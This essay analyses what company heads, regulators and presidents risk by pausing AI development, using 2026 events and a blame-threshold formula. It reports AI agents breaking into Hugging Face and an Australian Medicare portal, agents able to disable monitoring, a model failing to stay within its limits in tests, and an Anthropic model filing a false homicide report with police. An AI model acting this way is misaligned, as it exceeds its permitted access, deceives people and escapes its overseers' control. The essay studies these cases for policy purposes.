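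The people responsible suffered little beyond embarrassment. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI that July, while the company was still withholding the full model. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, both later founded AI companies. But critics of later warnings still bring up GPT-2, much as journalists expected people to remind the Center for Disease Control of swine flu. The precaution also did OpenAI little harm, since it delayed one model by nine months and no important product depended on that model.

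Four of OpenAI's directors, including Sutskever, faced worse consequences in November 2023 after they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom had been expecting to sell shares at a high price, had threatened to leave. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned after five days, and all four directors except Adam D'Angelo lost their seats.

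There is only weak evidence that this was a failed attempt to put safety before speed, as people often describe it. A law firm reviewed the events for OpenAI, which announced in March 2024 that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The case still shows what a director would face if she wanted to stop a training run. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without its staff, and both staff and investors stood to lose money immediately. The directors also gave so little explanation that outsiders couldn't judge whether they had been right. A director who published her evidence of danger might keep more support, although others might accuse her of revealing company secrets.

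### Whether AI has a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, explained the fear of ridicule in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He started with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Of eight groups of three real students, five never reported it, even when it made them cough.

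Yudkowsky thought this happens because nobody wants to look panicky. Each student stays calm while checking on the others, sees that they look calm too, and concludes there is probably no emergency. A fire alarm solves this, even though it is usually false and is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. He argued that no development in AI will do the same before AGI arrives, so people who wait until it is respectable to be alarmed will wait too long and should instead act on the evidence they already have.

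Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, agreed that shame about looking afraid makes people less cautious, but disputed that fire alarms remove this shame. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She thought that alarms get people out mostly because they wake people who are asleep, someone in authority insists that everyone leave, or the noise is unbearable. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to point to other than their own judgement.

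She argued that people usually respond to danger gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else smells smoke, someone else goes to look, and a few people risk embarrassment by calling it a fire early, which makes it easier for the rest. She gave the example of the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis that certain chemicals were damaging it, and several countries then banned them. She said this happened only because a few scientists had already worried and investigated. She admitted that this process might be too slow for AI.

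Latané and Darley themselves preferred a slightly different explanation, that other people's calm makes the smoke seem harmless. If they were right, an official surrounded by unworried colleagues may lower her estimate of the danger, and making it respectable to raise the alarm would not be enough to make her act. Yudkowsky's argument also concerns only embarrassment, and a chief executive who was not embarrassed by her fears could still worry about losing customers.

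The disagreement is about whether raising the alarm becomes less embarrassing gradually and early enough. That depends on how fast AI improves as well as on social psychology, since concern that builds slowly has less time to take effect if AI progress keeps accelerating.

### Anthropic's attempt to build an alarm

Grace also observed that people build fire alarms. Someone sets the rule for leaving the building long before there is a fire, so neither setting the rule nor obeying it later makes anyone look frightened. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 used a similar idea. It defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and set out the safeguards that a model at each level would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's wording that this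 system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its safeguards.

The policy was also an automatic trigger of the kind Weaver described, so a chief executive who paused could have told investors that she was following a published rule.

Anthropic removed the commitment in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. The newsletter Transformer reported the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that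 more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

A trigger for pausing protects an executive from blame only if everyone can see that its conditions have been met. When the tests are ambiguous, she has to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, and the pause becomes her own decision again. Anthropic said that in doubtful cases it had added the safeguards as a precaution. But safeguards cost the company much less than halting training would have, so this doesn't show that it would have paused on equally doubtful evidence.

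Anthropic also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to achieve. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This public-interest argument may be correct. But fear of losing business would favor the same choice, so we can't tell from the decision to drop the pledge which mattered more.

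Anthropic lost some trust by dropping the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with admitting that it wouldn't keep its promises. He also argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. If he is right, people will trust another company less if it promises to pause. Yet the criticism did Anthropic no visible commercial harm. In November 2026 the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

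### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a transparency law for advanced AI that the governor signed in December 2025. He then ran for Congress, promising independent safety tests and contingency plans that might include a "kill switch". Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $8 million opposing him. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, with most of the votes counted.

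Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* explains why it is hard to attribute his defeat to Leading the Future's campaign against him. Lasher was always the favourite. The retiring congressman and the governor both endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support him. Bores's chances on the betting market Kalshi rose from 10% to 31% after Leading the Future entered the race. An April poll had put him nine points behind. The attacks brought him national attention and prompted funds that favour AI safety to spend more than $19 million supporting him, including more than $13 million from a group that Anthropic indirectly finances.

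Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about this one election. Transformer compares the campaign to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that spent more than $40 million in 2024 opposing Senator Sherrod Brown and so warned others not to challenge its industry. Whatever the reason Bores lost, his race can deter a legislator from sponsoring an AI bill if she believes it could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. She can't be sure that supporters would also spend money to defend her. The advertising is an immediate cost, *c* in the formula, because it would appear years before anyone could know whether the danger was real.

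The race doesn't show that voters punish politicians for taking AI risk seriously. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the race. The experiments on disaster prevention also suggest that voters may welcome precautions when someone explains them. Transformer concluded that AI is not yet a winning issue for politicians, but that opposing the industry may not be catastrophic for them.

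### Suspicion and the president's refusal

Company heads who warn about AI face a further difficulty, because they may profit from regulation. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said in May 2025 that losing control of AI and losing jobs to it were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic exaggerated them to serve an agenda. That October he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. In August 2026 he compared a proposed body to test models before release to the DMV, the American licensing offices known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, collects these remarks.

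Outsiders can't easily tell whether an executive's warning is honest or self-interested, and the same is true of mayors who spend more on flood defences. An executive can counter the suspicion by giving up something valuable, such as a few weeks of her company's lead, but this means that even an honest executive has to accept a loss to be believed.

In September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for one (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, he thought the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle"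 AI.

A president who slowed AI could expect complaints about lost growth and falling share prices. If China then overtook the United States, opponents would blame him for that too. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Trump as seeing AI mainly as a contest with China. He can't run for president again, however, so voters could punish him mostly by voting against his party. He may also believe that the danger is exaggerated, which would explain his refusal to slow AI without any fear of blame.

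He has supported measures that would carry less political risk for him. His administration's accord with six companies is voluntary, and none of its published milestones requires anyone to slow down. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and would aim to have board committees review compliance by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Such an accord lets a president show concern without imposing a costly restriction, so critics will have little to blame him for if the danger proves unreal.

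Congress hasn't acted. Garekar describes it as divided and expects neither significant safety legislation nor global cooperation before a major incident. That would fit the claim that governments often change policy only after a visible failure.

### Pausing after an incident

OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 after security incidents involving its own AI agents. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September it paused training again and, as Reuters reported, shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The executives who made these decisions faced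 no visible penalty.

The executives who paused after incidents had much less to fear than OpenAI's staff in 2019. After an incident, people may blame an executive more for carrying on than for stopping. That makes it easier for her to act, as an accident abroad would for the regulator. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to someone who paused with no incident to point to. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to early action, because OpenAI acted on tests before the public could use the model, but the summer's incidents had already made such tests alarming.

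### Slowing down before any harm

Calling for a slowdown has become more respectable, much as Grace's account would predict. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system for governments and developers to decide together when to slow work on AI (The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026)). Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. In September Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed with it, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

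Support from rivals makes it harder to dismiss one executive as a crank or to hold him alone responsible. Ford wanted the same protection when he asked his scientists for a show of hands. But a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a coordinated slowdown that can't begin until governments agree. In his essay, Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, asked industry and democratic governments to manage the pace of AI together, and asked the United States to seek cooperation with China. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access, which it could do without falling behind.

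On 30 November Amodei went further and delayed training of Anthropic's next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said the industry had to slow down enough to steer safely. WPXI reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that he might extend it if dissatisfied with progress on safety. The delay is therefore the best recent example of slowing down before a catastrophe, although Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems.

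Investors didn't punish him. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45. They had gone on sale at $83 eleven days earlier. The rise isn't good evidence that investors were rewarding caution. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site, lists other possible reasons, including rumours of higher revenue and the addition of the shares to widely followed MSCI indexes. The shares had been volatile too, falling to $73.85 five days before the rise.

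Anthropic could also afford to wait. By its own unaudited figures, revenue in the third quarter was almost $17 billion, 47% more than in the second, and it could keep selling its existing models during the delay. A company that was losing customers might get a different reaction. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead.

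Anthropic's chief executive was also under pressure to slow down. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it unsafe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A chief executive who depends on employees who came to work on safety can therefore be blamed, long before any catastrophe, for not slowing down. Few legislators, and probably few heads of other companies, face much such pressure.

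Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. A company might start with a short trial for practical reasons, but the difference also suggests that an executive will risk a much longer delay, here at least four times as long, when rivals have to follow the same rule.

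## What decision-makers risk by missing an AI catastrophe

By December 2026 no AI system had caused a disaster that killed many people, so nobody knows what would happen to a company head or a president who had ignored a warning of one. The closest evidence comes from smaller failures that year, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) entered other organisations' computers without permission. The known damage was limited, but governments had to decide whom to blame for the agents' actions.

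### Who answered for the incidents of 2026

| Incident | Harm | What followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July | Access to its production database | State, Senate and federal investigations; a lawsuit by California |
| An OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June | Access to non-public data; OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records | A government review and plans for new laws |
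| An Anthropic model contacted the Philadelphia police in July | A false report of a homicide | Anthropic disclosed it in October, during a federal investigation |

By early December, no company had announced that an executive was leaving because of these incidents, and no authority had announced a fine or a criminal charge. But there were many investigations. In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" (City & State PA, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC had taken no formal action against either company by early November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de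 Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

Anthropic warned investors that the FTC's investigation might lead to substantial costs and force the company to redesign its models. Investors still bought its shares that month, so they apparently didn't expect the blame to be ruinous.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its officials had told his office that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). If a court counted each incident as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000. The court might count very differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California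 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But even if the company pays a large sum, the person who approved the tests may lose nothing.

Prosecutors and attorneys general can also bring cases against individual executives. Florida's attorney general had sued Altman personally as well as OpenAI in June, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. That suit concerns harm to people who used ChatGPT, including children, rather than the agents' break-ins, so it shows that a chief executive can be sued personally, but not that he would be after an agent got out of control.

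Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). OpenAI admitted in Sydney the next month that its conduct had been "not good enough", The Straits Times reported. Yet the federal police never opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. By November Albanese was calling the direct effects "minor" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no existing law. As with Agnès Buzyn in France, the lack of a legal duty seems to have protected people more than any argument that the situation was new.

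Some people did lose their jobs, but they were safety researchers rather than executives. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they called a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's outside investigation. He wrote that a manager had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns.

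Outsiders can't yet tell whether the researchers or OpenAI is right. If the researchers are right, an adviser who can only warn may have much more to lose than the usual account of blame assumes, at least when the warning goes outside the organisation. Even if OpenAI is right, the researchers' colleagues may become more careful about contacts outside the organisation, because they can't be sure of OpenAI's reasons either. Fewer warnings would then reach anyone with the authority to act on them.

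### What spreads the blame

OpenAI has already used the defence of shared responsibility. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that California had singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He had a point, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Such failures made OpenAI's look less unusual, but everyone still knew whose agents had entered Hugging Face. Pointing to other companies' failures would give better protection from blame after a catastrophe to which several companies' systems had contributed.

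Contractors give a company someone else to blame. When Meta had to explain an incident of its own, it blamed its testing partner, Irregular. An executive may have good reasons to hire outside testers, who are more independent than her own staff, but she also gains a possible scapegoat. An inquiry would have to find out who set up the test, who was supposed to watch it and who could have stopped it, and these might be three different organisations.

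People also disagree about what caused the break-ins. OpenAI said its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said reviews of the logs showed systems following their instructions. Bonta blamed a company culture that put growth before safety. If Ferguson is right, responsibility falls first on whoever wrote the instructions. If OpenAI is right, it falls on whoever decided to run such agents without enough supervision, and if Bonta is right, it extends to the company's leaders.

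After a much larger disaster, the evidence needed to settle such a dispute might not exist. Bonta noted that OpenAI itself had reported agents that could disable monitoring. An inquiry could still find the executive's emails and the safety team's memos, as the Fukushima inquiries did, but it might not be able to establish which system had done what.

None of these incidents shows what happens when states blame each other. If a disaster began with a model that one country had developed and another had copied, each government could accuse the other, and neither would willingly hand over its records. An American president could also argue that stopping American companies would have achieved nothing because a Chinese company would have caused the same disaster. After Fukushima, the Japanese state successfully argued that intervening would not have prevented the accident.

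### What makes a miss easier to trace

The heads of AI companies will find it harder than most people to plead ignorance of the risk. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and many others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. TEPCO's executives had signed no comparable statement before the Fukushima disaster.

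Bonta has already used OpenAI's warnings against it. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in unprecedented, but he called it "entirely foreseeable" and notes in his complaint that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for almost ten years. He also alleges that it missed clear signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The state attorneys general complained in their letter to Altman of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct", which made the lack of a precedent sound like an aggravating factor. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in.

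A general warning is still much weaker evidence than a specific one. Someone who said in 2023 that AI might kill everyone didn't predict a particular failure in a particular test, just as an intelligence brief about hijackings didn't predict aircraft flying into buildings. Treating general warnings as admissions would also wrongly reward companies that had never mentioned the danger, because Bonta would have had less to quote from them.

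Legal duties would produce more specific records. Audit duties such as those in Illinois's SB 315 make a dated finding more likely to reach a named person before anything goes wrong. Australia plans to require companies to report harmful behaviour by their systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged was still at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that report promptly are likely to receive some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a reporting duty would give companies a reason not to look for incidents, since they can't report incidents they haven't found.

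The Australian government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their AI models from doing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposal as described applies to companies, so it would make harm easier to attribute to an executive personally only if the final law also placed a duty on individuals.

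In the United States, Donald Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in October. The title makes Clayton easy to blame if AI causes a catastrophe. Unless Congress or the president gives him the power to stop a training run, he could answer that he had no power to stop one. He might also share the blame with Ferguson, who co-chairs a task force Trump created, which has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. The appointment may make it harder to blame Trump himself, as a minister's written duty made it harder to blame her superior, Carlos Mazón, in Valencia.

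### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can improve faster than researchers can establish its dangers. Governments that act on early, limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared or with no time to act.

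More research doesn't always reduce the uncertainty, because the models keep changing, as Anthropic found when it tested its models' knowledge of biological weapons. An official who waits can therefore give the respectable explanation that the evidence was incomplete, and cite the report itself as support.

The same report would also count against her. Like the Fukushima earthquake assessment, it is a warning with a date on it from a body that governments set up. The Tokyo District Court would probably have considered such a report sufficient reason to act, while the Tokyo High Court might have pointed to experts' disagreements about whether or when AI could cause a catastrophe.

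An incident can weaken the excuse of incomplete evidence, but only for similar dangers. After July 2026, no AI company could plausibly claim not to know that agents might escape from a test. The break-in was much weaker evidence that an AI system could kill a million people. An executive who ignored that possibility in December 2026 could still say that nothing like it had happened.

### Whether blame arrives before the next decision

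Punishing small failures can make people more careful before a large one, but only if the punishment, or at least the criticism, comes in time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates for the Australian case. The agent got into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

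That adds up to 92 days, of which 54 passed before the first known record of the incident inside OpenAI. For another 29 days the company knew and the Australian government didn't. If a law had required a report within three days of discovery, Albanese's office could have known by about 15 August, five weeks earlier than it did, though the law wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days.

Blame for the Hugging Face break-in came faster. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and in August the attorneys general wrote and OpenAI paused some of its training. California sued almost four months after the disclosure, and a trial may take years. By then, Americans had voted in midterm elections that Information Age described as "something of a referendum" on data centres and AI regulation.

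If a company decides every three months whether to train or release a more powerful model, criticism from the press, employees and politicians can influence its next decision. A court judgment that took three years would come after twelve decisions, and the executive who made the first may have left. Quick blame therefore matters more than legal penalties for a fast-moving technology. Quick blame is also less accurate, because journalists and politicians have to judge before anyone has examined the logs.

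The danger can develop quickly. Burke said that the time between someone finding a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

Officials who neglect a slow danger can expect the disaster to fall in a successor's term, as British health secretaries could with pandemic stockpiles. If AI progress keeps accelerating, a company head who dismisses a warning may still be in office when the disaster comes a year later. The disaster would then be easier to trace to her decision than with most novel risks. But if AI went from minor break-ins to a lasting loss of control within a few months, there might be no time for punishing small failures to change anyone's behaviour.

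### The formula for three decision-makers

Suppose a company head, a regulator and a president each consider a three-month halt to training more powerful models. The company head can stop only her own company. The president can stop every company in the country, and so can the regulator, under a law the United States doesn't have. As before, the blame for a false alarm, F, is 1 for each of them. The other values are invented, though the incidents and earlier cases suggest their rough order.

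| | Immediate loss from halting (*c*) | Attributability (*a*) | Blame for a limited incident (*M*) | Blame for a disaster or loss of control (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 20 |
| Regulator | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| President | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 |

The blame for a limited incident is low because no executive had announced they were leaving over the incidents of 2026. The company head has the most to lose after a disaster, since she could lose her post and a fortune and face prosecution. The regulator loses no customers by halting training, so industry complaints count only towards F. The president's attributability is close to two in eight, the share of elected leaders who resigned after earlier disasters.

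Two more values depend on the outcome rather than the person. The chance that critics keep the power to punish, *s*, is 1 for a limited incident and for a mass-casualty disaster with survivors, but 0.05 for an irreversible loss of control. The chance of proving that an averted danger was real, *e*, is 0.5 for a limited incident, because similar incidents elsewhere would be good evidence, and 0.1 for the other two. The threshold is (c + F) / (a·s·M + e·F). "None" means the formula gives more than 100%.

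| Threshold for halting | Limited incident | Mass-casualty disaster | Irreversible loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | none (115%) | 9% | none (167%) |
| Regulator | none (111%) | 12% | none (200%) |
| President | none (231%) | 48% | none (600%) |

Who would halt training also depends on the chance of each outcome. We assume that a limited incident is 80% likely at each company over the period, and that the other two outcomes each have a 15% chance, split equally among five American companies. By halting her own training, the company head can then remove only three of the 15 percentage points for each of those two outcomes. We also assume, generously, that a three-month halt gives researchers enough time to remove the danger.

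**Limited incident.** All three would wait. The company head would wait because of the immediate loss, c. If c fell from 0.5 to zero, her threshold would fall to 77% and she would halt. That may happen after a first incident, as OpenAI's pauses suggest. For the regulator and the president, the decision depends on the size of the measure. If stricter monitoring of tests carried a tenth of a halt's c and F and worked equally well, the thresholds would be about 18% for the company head, 22% for the regulator and 75% for the president, and all three would act. Governments responded to the incidents with reporting orders and plans for oversight, which caused them little loss, rather than with halts.

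**Mass-casualty disaster.** Only the regulator would halt, because 15% is above her threshold of 12%. If a vague law or a second agency with the same powers cut attributability from 0.8 to 0.6, her threshold would rise to 16% and she would wait. The company head would wait because her company's share of the risk is 3%, well below her threshold of 9%. If the whole danger came from her company, she would halt. A company far ahead of its rivals is closer to that position than one of five equal competitors.

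The president's threshold is so high that, with a 15% chance of disaster, halting would be safer for him only if he were almost certain of being blamed. Reducing what he would lose by halting is more realistic. If other countries agreed to slow down too, so that c fell to zero and F to 0.4, his threshold would be about 13% and he would halt. Public support from the heads of AI companies could also reduce how much a false alarm would hurt him.

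**Irreversible loss of control.** All three would wait again, this time because of underdeterrence. The regulator would halt only if s were above about 82%. An s that high would mean that people probably kept the power to punish her and the loss of control was not really irreversible. No value of s would make the other two halt, because even at s = 1 their thresholds would be the same as for a mass-casualty disaster.

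The president could still change his decision because of what he himself stands to lose. He would halt if he thought that dying, or living under AI systems nobody could correct, would be more than about ten times as bad for him as a false alarm. The company head would have to think it about 49 times as bad, because her halt removes only a fifth of the danger. If half the risk came from companies in other countries, the president's threshold would double to about 20 times.

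Most people would probably consider their own death much worse than that, so the result depends on whether the president believes the warning. If he considered his own death 50 times as bad as a false alarm, he would halt training if he put the chance of a loss of control he could prevent above about 3%, but would wait if he put it at 1%.
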